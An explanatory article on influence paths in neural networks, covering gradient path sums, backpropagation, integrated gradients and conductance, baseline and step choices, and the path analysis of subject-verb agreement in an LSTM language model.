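# Influence paths in neural networks: how they are defined, found and tested

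## Gradients as sums over paths

An influence path is a chain of connected units in a neural network through which a change at one end strongly affects the other. Researchers look for such paths when they know what a trained network does but not how. For instance, a language model usually prefers "the boys near the tree run" to "the boys near the tree runs", so the plural "boys" must affect the verb. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) introduced influence paths to study this case in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (an LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time). They argue that if the verb changes when the subject does, the model has picked up agreement in some form. But that alone does not show whether the model applies a general rule or relies on statistics about which words tend to occur together. Investigating this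 further requires knowing which internal components carry the change from the noun to the verb.

Influence paths are easy to confuse with influence functions because of their similar names, but they are separate tools. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes influence functions as a way to estimate how a model's predictions would change if someone retrained it without a given training example. Path analysis follows a signal through the already trained network and does not use the training data.

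### From network to graph

A neural network is a long calculation made up of small repeated parts called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. One common function outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With this function, a neuron is said to fire when its total is positive. Neurons are arranged in layers, each working on the outputs of the layer before, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

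Most current language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads and skip connections. An attention head lets the representation of one token (a word or a piece of a word) take in information from the representations of other tokens. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Both increase the number of paths a signal can take. In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) point out that the signal entering an attention layer splits between the skip connection and the attention mechanism. Inside the mechanism, it splits again into queries, keys and values. The queries and keys together determine how much one token draws on another, and the values hold the information that the token receives.

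Researchers describe routes through a network precisely by drawing its arithmetic as a computation graph. Each node is a quantity that the network computes, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first feeds directly into the second. The edges are directed and never form a loop, so following them from an input eventually leads to the output. The forward pass computes the output by working through the nodes in order, each one after the nodes that feed it.

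The computation graph shows which quantities depend on which, and derivatives measure how strongly. The derivative of *v* with respect to *u* is the rate at which *v* changes as *u* changes. If it is 3, raising *u* by 0.01 raises *v* by about 0.03. The gradient of a network's output is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the inputs. It can be used to estimate how the output would change, but only for small changes to the inputs, because it treats the network as linear near the current input.

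The gradient graph is the computation graph with each edge labelled by its local derivative, the rate at which the node at the end of the edge changes with the node at its start while the end node's other inputs stay fixed. Writers on automatic differentiation, which means computing derivatives by program, call it the linearized computational graph. The labels are easy to obtain because each node performs one elementary operation with a known derivative. For example, if a node multiplies *u* by *w*, the edge from *u* has the label *w*.

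That example also shows that the labels depend on the input. The computation graph stays the same from one sentence to the next, but the numbers on the gradient graph change because *w* changes. For neurons that either fire or output zero, an edge into a firing neuron is labeled with the neuron's weight, and an edge into a silent neuron is labeled zero.

### The chain rule, path by path

Local derivatives describe single steps. The chain rule of calculus combines them into the effect of a distant node. Along a single chain the rates multiply: if *u* changes twice as fast as *s*, and *t* changes three times as fast as *u*, then *t* changes six times as fast as *s*. Where the graph branches and the branches meet again, the effects that arrive by different branches add. Put together, these two facts give a formula for any graph without loops:

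$$\frac{dt}{ds}=\sum_{p\,\in\,P(s,t)}\ \prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}$$

*P*(*s*,*t*) is the set of all paths from *s* to *t*. The rule multiplies the edge labels along each path, then adds up the products. *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete* (Bentert, Crane and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in this form and credits it to F. L. Bauer, who published it in 1974 in work on rounding error. Du and colleagues call these paths Bauer paths.

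A small network makes the formula concrete. It has one input *s*, a first hidden layer with neurons *a* and *b*, a second hidden layer with neurons *c* and *d*, and one output *t*. Eight edges join them, with these local derivatives:

- *s* to *a*: 2, and *s* to *b*: 1
- *a* to *c*: 1, and *a* to *d*: 1
- *b* to *c*: 3, and *b* to *d*: −5
- *c* to *t*: 2, and *d* to *t*: 1

A path has to choose between *a* and *b* and then between *c* and *d*, so there are four.

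| Path | Product of the edge derivatives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *a*, *c*, *t* | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |
| *s*, *a*, *d*, *t* | 2 × 1 × 1 | 2 |
| *s*, *b*, *c*, *t* | 1 × 3 × 2 | 6 |
| *s*, *b*, *d*, *t* | 1 × (−5) × 1 | −5 |
| Sum | | 7 |

The derivative of *t* with respect to *s* is therefore 7. We can check this by following a small change through the network. If *s* rises by 0.01, *a* rises by 0.02 and *b* by 0.01. The neuron *c* receives 0.02 from *a* and 0.03 from *b*, so it rises by 0.05. The neuron *d* receives 0.02 from *a* and −0.05 from *b*, so it falls by 0.03. The output gains 0.10 through *c* and loses 0.03 through *d*, so it rises by 0.07, which is seven times the change in *s*.

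Suppose now that the hidden neurons either fire or output zero, and that all four are firing. The labels on the edges into them are then their weights. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) defines the influence of one unit on another as the derivative, and states that in such networks it is the sum of the products of weights over all active paths, meaning paths whose units are all firing. If some other input leaves *d* silent, both paths through *d* drop out and the derivative becomes 4 + 6 = 10, even though the weights have not changed. A path's value at a single input may therefore be untypical, which is one reason researchers usually average over a set of inputs.

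### The same number from a single backward sweep

The number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the network, so computing gradients by listing them is impractical. Training instead uses backpropagation, which computes the same sum without forming each path's product separately. It starts at the output and works backwards, storing at each node the derivative of the output with respect to that node. To compute this derivative, it multiplies the label of each edge leaving the node by the value stored at the edge's far end, then adds the results.

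In the small network the sweep runs as follows:

1. At *t* the value is 1, since any quantity changes at the same rate as itself.
2. At *c* it is 2 × 1 = 2, and at *d* it is 1 × 1 = 1.
3. At *a* it is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.
4. At *b* it is 3 × 2 + (−5) × 1 = 1.
5. At *s* it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

The sweep used each of the eight edges exactly once. Multiplying out the four paths separately means reading twelve labels, three for each path, because paths that share an edge read it again each time. The saving comes from the distributive law of ordinary arithmetic. The paths through *a* all begin with the same factor of 2, so one can take it outside a bracket and add up the rest first:

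$$2\,(1\cdot 2+1\cdot 1)+1\,(3\cdot 2-5\cdot 1)=2\cdot 3+1\cdot 1=7$$

Storing and reusing the answers to parts of a large problem in this way is called dynamic programming, and *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) describes backpropagation as a dynamic program for Bauer's sum. Saving four readings out of twelve is modest, but the saving grows quickly as layers are added. If every layer has the same width, each new layer adds a fixed number of edges but multiplies the number of paths.

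The running time is linear in the size of the graph, meaning that twice as many edges take about twice as long. *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-calculus with Linear Negation* (2019) gives the reason in terms of the procedure itself: the backward phase scans each edge once and performs a constant number of operations there. The same sweep also serves every input at once. A worked example by McGreivy (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics*, uses the function

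$$y=\sin(e^{x_1}x_2)+\frac{x_1^2}{x_2}$$

at the point where the first input is 2 and the second is 4. One backward sweep gives both derivatives, about −7.42 for the first input and −2.36 for the second. Each is again a sum over two paths. For the first input, the path through the exponential and the sine has a product of about −8.42, and the path through the square and the division has a product of 1.

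The calculation can also run in the other direction, called forward mode, as the hand check with the change of 0.01 did. Forward mode takes just as little computation for one input, but it must start again for each further input, and a network can have thousands. The backward direction needs extra memory, because the program must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward sweep reaches them. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) cites the Baur–Strassen theorem, which says that for a function with a single output, computing the whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many inputs there are.

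The backward sweep is older than its use in neural networks. Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, used it to find how much each small rounding error in a long calculation affects the final result, which amounts to finding the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value. For each operation, Linnainmaa's Algorithm T saves the locations of the operands and the derivatives with respect to them. It then reads these records in reverse, multiplies each operation's coefficient by the local derivative for each operand, and adds the product to that operand's running total. On a polynomial of degree one thousand, computing the derivatives made the run take about twenty times as long, a ratio that Linnainmaa thought a lower-level programming language might halve.

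When a function has many inputs and many outputs, neither the forward nor the backward sweep is necessarily the best. Bentert and colleagues proved that finding the order of elimination with the fewest multiplications is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Path analysis largely avoids this problem because it explains one output number at a time. The backward sweep takes little computation for a single number, even if another order might save a few multiplications.

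### What the sum leaves out

Backpropagation is efficient, but it returns only the total, 7, from which nobody can recover the 4, 2, 6 and −5 that went into it. A network with one path worth 7, or with a thousand paths of mixed sign that sum to 7, would give the same result. Du and colleagues point out that gradients in general are aggregates over all the Bauer paths, so they contain no information about, for example, whether a few paths dominate the rest.

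Breaking the total down by neuron doesn't help much either. The strongest path in the network and the only path that pushes the output down both run through *b*. But *b* looks like a minor component, because its paths sum to 6 − 5 = 1, while those through *a* sum to 4 + 2 = 6. Backpropagation had already added the 6 and the −5 when it stored the value 1 at *b*.

This offsetting of positive and negative paths is called cancellation, and it can be total. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, illustrate it with a toy model that has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and computes *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*. The input *a* reaches the output directly, with a derivative of 1, and also through a neuron that supplies the product term, with a derivative of −*b*. When *b* equals 1, the two derivatives sum to zero, so the gradient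 makes *a* look irrelevant even though it affects the output through two paths of equal strength.

Trained networks also contain arrangements of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car-detecting neuron responds positively to wheels in the lower part of its view and windows in the upper part, and negatively when those positions are reversed. The neuron relies on both the positive and negative contributions to pick out cars. Adding up the effects of wheels across all positions could partly cancel the two contributions and understate both. Liu and colleagues conclude that excitation and inhibition, terms they borrow from neuroscience for positive and negative contributions, belong to paths and not to units. For example, neuron *b* in the small network raises the output through *c* and lowers it through *d*.

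## How the influence of a path is defined

A path's value changes from input to input, so an analyst who wants a representative score must choose which inputs to average over. The analyst must also choose which output number to explain. Lu and colleagues adopted both choices from an earlier measure of the influence of single neurons.

### The averaged gradient of a neuron

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part, *h*, turns an input *x* into the activations of the neurons in that layer, meaning the values they output. The upper part, *g*, turns those activations into the number the analyst wants to explain. The influence of neuron *j* is the derivative of *g* with respect to that neuron's activation, averaged over a set of inputs *D*:

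$$\chi_j=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

The set *D* is the distribution of interest. If it holds a single image, the formula gives the ordinary gradient at that image. If it holds many pictures of cats, the result shows which neurons matter for cats in general. The number that *g* produces, called the quantity of interest, can be the network's score for "cat", or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" to study how the network tells them apart. Leino and colleagues used such a difference to find out why the image classifier VGG16 scores "sports car" above "convertible". In most of their pictures, the most influential group of neurons responded to the car's top.

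Leino and colleagues also tested whether the influential neurons are enough to recognise a class. They kept only the neurons with the largest positive and negative influence in one layer of VGG16, less than a quarter of the total, and used the reduced network to separate one class from all others. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw pictures, the reduced one 71%, and a network reduced to its most active neurons 21%. For pelicans the figures were 65%, 95% and 79%. None of these networks produced false positives. Leino and colleagues chose the number of neurons that gave the best result, which makes the reduced networks look better, but they did so for both rankings, so the test is fair evidence that averaged gradients pick out useful neurons better than activity alone.

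### Integrated gradients

A gradient measured at a single input value can miss an obvious cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is not 0.

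Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x*′, a neutral input such as a black image. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here *q* is the quantity of interest, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

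In Leino and colleagues' terms, the distribution of interest is now a set of inputs spread evenly along the line. Their definition does not include the multiplication by the change in the input. Writers on integrated gradients also call the line a "path", but it runs through the space of possible inputs, not through the network like an influence path.

### From neurons to paths

Neither measure shows by which route an input affects the output. Lu and colleagues start from a requirement: if one splits an input's influence among routes, the shares should add up to the whole. The chain rule provides such a split. Averaging the chain-rule sum over *D* leaves one term for each path *p*, and that term is the path's influence:

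$$\chi_p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ \prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}(x)\right]$$

The influence of a path is the product of the edge labels along it, averaged over the inputs in *D*. Averaging the labels before multiplying them can give a different answer. Suppose a path has two edges, with labels 1 and 0 for half of the inputs and 0 and 1 for the other half. The product is 0 for every input, so the average product is 0. Multiplying the average labels would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even though a signal never gets through both edges.

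The path can start at an input or at any internal neuron. If it starts at an internal neuron, adding up all the paths from there to the output gives back the neuron's influence as Leino and colleagues define it. If it starts at an input and *D* is the line from a baseline, the analyst multiplies by the change in that input, as in integrated gradients. Lu and colleagues build this factor into the graph as an extra input node. The result is the path's contribution:

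$$C_p=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\ \prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\ d\alpha$$

Each derivative is evaluated at the point on the line given by *α*. Liu and colleagues use this formula in their method, Complete Path Contribution, and state that it is mathematically equivalent to influence paths. They add a systematic account of how the contributions of paths combine into the contributions of larger parts of a network.

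### Why the contributions add up

The contributions of all paths sum to the change in the quantity of interest between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness, and the proof is short. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, *q* goes from its value at the baseline to its value at the input, so the change equals the integral of the rate d*q*/d*α*. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum over paths, in which each input *i* moves at the constant rate *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. The number of paths is finite, so the sum can move outside the integral:

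$$q(x)-q(x')=\int_0^1\frac{dq}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\sum_p\,(x_{i}-x'_{i})\prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,d\alpha=\sum_p C_p$$

In each term, *i* is the input where the path starts. The argument requires *q* to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from the usual kinds of neurons meet this condition.

For example, the toy model of Liu and colleagues computes *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*. Suppose a neuron *c* computes the product *a* × *b*, and the output *t* subtracts it from *a* + *b*. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and the actual input is 1 for both. At the point *α* on the line, both inputs equal *α*, so the edges from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *c* both have the label *α*.

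| Path | Product at the point *α* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *t* | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *c*, *t* | *α* × (−1) | −1/2 |
| *b*, *c*, *t* | *α* × (−1) | −1/2 |
| *b*, *t* | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 1 |

The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at the input, so the sum is right. The two paths from *a* cancel completely in the gradient at the input but only partly when averaged over the line, so *a* gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

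### Adding up some of the paths

That last figure is the integrated gradient of *a*. More generally, summing over some of the paths gives the contribution of whatever those paths have in common.

| Paths in the sum | What the sum measures | Value in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| All that start at *a* | Integrated gradient of *a* | 1/2 |
| All that pass through *c* | Conductance of *c* | −1 |
| All that use the edge from *a* to *c* | Contribution of the edge | −1/2 |
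| All | Change in the output | 1 |

Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness. However one divides the paths into groups, the contributions of the groups add up to the total, provided that the groups don't overlap and include every path. In a plain layered network, grouping paths by the neuron they pass through in one layer meets both conditions. In a transformer, some paths bypass a layer through the skip connection, so Liu and colleagues count that connection as another route alongside the attention heads.

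These sums can be computed without listing the paths. At each point on the line, setting the unwanted nodes and edges to zero and running a single backward pass gives the total for all the remaining paths.

### Why conductance replaced internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance as a correction to the measure of Leino and colleagues, which they call internal influence. For a neuron *y*, and with the line from the baseline as the distribution of interest, the two are

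$$\text{internal influence}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\,d\alpha\qquad\qquad\text{conductance}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The additional factor is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. Without it, a neuron whose activation stays constant can get a high score just because the output would respond if that activation changed.

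Internal influence can even have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network that flips the sign of its input and passes the result through one neuron to the output. When the input goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's internal influence is +1, because raising its value would raise the output. Its conductance is −1, because its value fell and lowered the output.

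Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures on 100 photographs. They switched off one filter at a time in an image classifier (a filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern) and recorded how far the score of the predicted label dropped. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop, internal influence 0.487 and plain activation 0.07. Multiplying the activation by the gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92, but they warn that the test is biased towards this measure, because switching off a single filter is much like taking a gradient. When they removed several filters at once, it took an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance to change the predicted label, whereas removing the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

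The sample was small because their way of computing conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) gave a faster way in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. They showed that conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the curve that its activations trace as the input moves. It can therefore be computed by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adding up the results.

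The curve cannot be replaced with a straight line between the layer's first and last activations. In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) proved that any fixed route that ignores the layers below can give a hidden neuron a score that differs from that of the one input that determines it.

Leino and colleagues rejected the criticism of internal influence. They distinguish influence, meaning how sensitive the output is to a neuron, from attribution, meaning how much of the output is due to it, and they see no reason why influences should add up to the change in the output. Both answers are correct in the sign-flipping network, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output, but the neuron did lower it. An analyst who wants to divide an actual change in the output among paths, however, needs the shares to add up to that change, so conductance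 is the right measure for that purpose.

### What to explain, and over which inputs

The quantity of interest determines which paths can have a nonzero score. If it is the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", a path that raises both equally gets zero, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Lu and colleagues explain the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one to cancel such shared effects. Shrikumar and colleagues use the scores before they are converted to probabilities, because probabilities saturate.

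Analysts also often want a result for a whole dataset rather than one input. Averaging contributions over the dataset preserves completeness, but a path that is strongly positive on half of the inputs and strongly negative on the other half averages to zero. In *Interpretability*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research avoids this by using the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared values. Such paths then still show up as strong, but the results no longer add up to the change in the output.

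### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gets a score near zero, such as a black image, or for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. However, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with a black baseline, every black pixel gets exactly zero credit because it is the same as in the baseline. In a picture of a blackbird, for example, the bird's black pixels would misleadingly get no credit.

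Recent tests on image classifiers confirm that the choice of baseline affects pixel scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.156 on a measure of quality with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of the method on two classifiers. Single-colour baselines mostly gave results close to those for black. Random noise gave the best match between the highlighted region and the object on one classifier, but made the match 31% worse on the other. Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them, according to *FRInGe* (2026).

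Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on paths. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and chose one neuron in the first hidden layer. A signal from that neuron can pass through any of 128 neurons in the second layer and any of 128 in the third, which makes 16,384 paths to the output for the digit 3. They computed each path's contribution on 1,012 images of a 3, using black, gray, white and the average digit image as baselines.

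Changing the baseline from black to another generally kept more than 80% of the same paths among the strongest 10, 100 or 1,000. This comparison excludes a little under half of the images, because on those the chosen neuron was inactive along the whole line and every path scored zero.

On most of the remaining images, almost every path also kept its sign, but on a few, nearly all the signs flipped. These images activated the chosen neuron only weakly, to a level between its activations on black and on the other baseline. Moving to the image from one baseline therefore raised the neuron's activation, while moving from the other lowered it. All 16,384 paths run through that neuron, so their signs reversed together. A path's sign thus depends partly on the baseline, particularly for neurons that the input barely activates. The evidence comes from a single neuron in a small network, but the same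 thing can happen wherever a neuron's activation lies between its values at two baselines.

The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first input is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. An older method from economics changes one input at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input half the credit. With either method, the credits sum to the change in the function's output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

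They claimed that the only methods that satisfy a short list of desirable properties, including completeness, are those that follow a line or curve from baseline to input without doubling back. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false as stated, because methods whose curves double back also satisfy the list, and they fixed it by adding a condition. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them make assumptions and recommend reporting those assumptions with every result.

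### The number of steps

A program approximates the integral by taking gradients at a limited number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. By completeness, the contributions should add up to the change in the output, so if they don't, the analyst needs more points.

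Passing this test does not guarantee that the values of individual paths are accurate. With 8 steps, the total in the digit network was within 1% of the change in the output, but on 179 images every path through the chosen neuron had a value of exactly zero, presumably because the neuron was not firing at any of the points. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the values of individual paths with those at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution, and the lists of strongest paths agreed by more than 90% on the vast majority of images.

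Larger networks need more steps. For an image transformer, Liu and colleagues found that the sum of the contributions differed from the total by 1.8% at 128 steps and 0.2% at 512 for pictures of pill bottles. For convertibles, the difference was still 1.1% at 512 steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites earlier evidence that integrated gradients are noisy on deep models and take a lot of computation to calculate accurately.

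### What counts as a node

Before scoring any path, the analyst has to choose the graph's granularity, which is how much of the network each node stands for. Lu and colleagues draw the same LSTM as two graphs, one whose nodes are single neurons and one whose nodes are whole gates, groups of neurons that control what the network stores and passes on. Both graphs describe the same computation, but their paths and scores differ. When nodes stand for groups, each edge has a matrix of derivatives instead of a single number, and multiplying the matrices along a path adds up the scores of all the neuron-level paths within it.

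The coarse score is therefore exact, but it hides contributions that offset each other within the group. For example, merging *c* and *d* in the small network with four paths leaves a single path through *b*, with a score of only 1.

The scores also depend on the basis, meaning the set of axes along which the analyst reads a layer's activations. Suppose raising *s* by 1 raises both *u* and *v* by 1, and the output is *u* − *v*. The path through *u* is then worth 1 and the path through *v* is worth −1. The same layer can also be described by the sum *m* = *u* + *v* and the difference *n* = *u* − *v*. Raising *s* changes only *m*, and the output depends only on *n*, so both paths are worth 0. The total is 0 in both descriptions, even though the first has two strong paths.

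Apollo Research argues that a network's hidden layers have no obviously preferred axes, which would make the scores of individual paths partly a matter of convention. This is less of a problem where a layer applies its function to each neuron separately, because this makes the neurons the preferred axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives evidence that it matters where activations are read in transformers. A transformer's blocks of ordinary neurons end with a matrix that mixes the neurons' activations, and earlier comparisons read the values after the mixing. Reading them before it gave significantly sparser circuits, meaning that fewer components were needed to account for a behaviour.

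## Ranking every path in an LSTM language model

When each node stands for a whole gate, an LSTM reading a short sentence has few enough paths for a program to score them all. Lu and colleagues scored every path for subject-verb agreement to find out whether a language model follows a general rule.

### The agreement task

The form of an English present-tense verb depends on the grammatical number of its subject (singular or plural). Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test for neural networks. The tester gives the network a sentence up to the verb and checks which form it predicts. A language model scores every possible next word, so the tester only has to compare the scores of "run" and "runs".

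Most sentences are easy because the subject is close to the verb. The harder ones contain an attractor, which is a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number. In "the boys near the tree run", the attractor is "tree", and a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "runs". Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM specifically to predict the verb's number. With singular subjects, it made errors in 0.4% of sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb, and in 6.5% of those where the last noun before the verb was an attractor. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

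Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got much better results from carefully tuned LSTMs that had no training in grammar. The English test sentences had at least three words between the two words that had to agree, and the best networks gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one 81% of the time. The networks still got 74% right when random words of the same grammatical type replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. These replacements made the sentences nonsense, so associations between words, such as "dogs" and "bark", no longer helped.

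Lu and colleagues analysed a network from that study, which has two layers of 650 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They tested it on sentences that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues had generated for *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). These sentences follow templates such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", with every combination of singular and plural nouns. On this template, the network chose the right verb form about 99% of the time when the two nouns before the verb had the same number. When they differed, its accuracy was 87% for singular subjects and 92% for plural ones.

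### Gates and cell state

Each word enters an LSTM as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. As the network reads, each layer maintains two further lists: the cell state *c*, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state *h*, which is its output. At word number *t* a layer computes

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t\qquad\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The candidate cell state, *c̃*, is the new content from the current word, and its values are also between −1 and 1. The other three quantities are gates, with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate *i* sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

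The layer computes the candidate and the three gates from its current input and its previous hidden state. The second layer takes the first layer's hidden state as input, and the second layer's hidden state determines the scores for the next word. When a forget gate is 1 and the matching input gate is 0, the cell state stays the same from one word to the next, so an LSTM can store information about an early word for later use.

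### Isolating grammatical number

To measure how the subject's number affects the quantity of interest, the correct verb form's lead over the wrong one, Lu and colleagues need a baseline that differs from the real sentence only in that number. A vector of zeros would remove the whole word, so they average the embeddings of the singular and the plural instead:

$$w^0=\frac{w_{\text{boy}}+w_{\text{boys}}}{2}$$

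This vector probably doesn't match any English word. Lu and colleagues treat it as a version of the noun without number, and cite research in which arithmetic on embeddings preserved meaning. They average gradients along the line from the neutral noun to the real one, leaving the other words unchanged. By completeness, the contributions of all paths sum to how much the subject's number adds to the correct verb form's lead. But if the midpoint is not neutral for the network, results for singular and plural subjects are not strictly comparable.

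### The strongest path

With gates as nodes, a signal can get from a layer's input to its hidden state in four ways. It can go through the output gate, or through the forget gate, the input gate or the candidate, which all feed the cell state. If the verb comes directly after the subject, the signal has these four options in each of the two layers, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 paths. A phrase such as "near the car" between the subject and verb raises the count to 6,946, and one more word raises it to 41,561.

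Lu and colleagues found that the same path had the most influence in all the sentence types they report. It runs as follows:

1. The subject's embedding feeds the first layer's candidate cell state.
2. The candidate enters the first layer's cell state, which feeds its hidden state.
3. The first layer's hidden state feeds the second layer's candidate, which enters the second layer's cell state. Up to this point, everything happens while the network is reading the subject.
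4. The signal stays in the second layer's cell state until the last word before the verb.
5. It then passes into the second layer's hidden state and from there to the scores of the two verb forms.

They call this the primary path and consider it the simplest way for the network to store one bit of information. The signal enters through the candidates, which they think can hold more information than the gates because their range is wider.

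The local derivatives explain why this path is strong. The derivative on the edge from one cell state to the next is the forget gate's value, so holding the signal over several words multiplies it by that value at each word. After three words, 86% of the signal remains if the forget gate is 0.95 each time, but only 12.5% if it is 0.5.

| Sentence type | Paths from the subject | Primary path's share, singular subject | Primary path's share, plural subject |
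|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| "the boy near the car greets" | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| "the boy near the car kindly greets" | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The share is the fraction of the total positive influence that comes from the primary path, averaged over sentences. If all 6,946 paths had equal shares, each would have about 0.014%, so a share of 10% is roughly 700 times as much.

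Lu and colleagues also report a *t*-value, which is unrelated to the *t*-test in statistics. It is the probability that the primary path has more influence than a randomly chosen path on a randomly chosen sentence. It rounds to 1.0 for singular subjects but is between 0.91 and 0.93 for plural subjects. In plural sentences with "near the car", an average of about 600 of the 6,946 paths therefore have at least as much influence as the primary path. The primary path is the strongest on average, but not in every plural sentence. It could rank near the bottom in a few sentences or slightly below the top in many.

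Lu and colleagues suggest that the share is lower for plural subjects because the network defaults to the plural, whose verb forms are also infinitives and therefore more common. But Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had found the opposite default in the same network. They separated the subject's contribution to each verb's score from that of constants built into the gates during training. On the "near the car" template, the constants alone gave the right verb form for about 99% of singular subjects and at most 7% of plural ones. The singular was thus the default, even though the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text, so the lower share for plural subjects needs another explanation.

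### Two neurons on the path

The primary gate-level path still combines all the neurons in each layer. Listing every neuron-level path in the network would have taken far too long, so Lu and colleagues first found the strongest gate-level path, then split only the part where the second layer's cell state holds the signal. In that part, the direct connection from one word to the next links each neuron's cell state only to itself, so there are 650 separate paths. Tracking a neuron in the first layer as well would have produced 422,500 paths (650 × 650).

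In every sentence type, neurons 125 and 337 of the second layer each had more influence than a randomly chosen neuron at least 97% of the time.

Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two neurons by ablation. They set each of the network's 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and tested agreement again. They numbered both layers together, so neuron 125 is their unit 776 and neuron 337 is their unit 988, although Lu and colleagues pair them the other way round in their text. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor fell from 92% to 48%. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87% to 54%. No other neuron had a comparable effect. Because the two methods work so differently, finding the same neurons with both is good evidence that these neurons matter.

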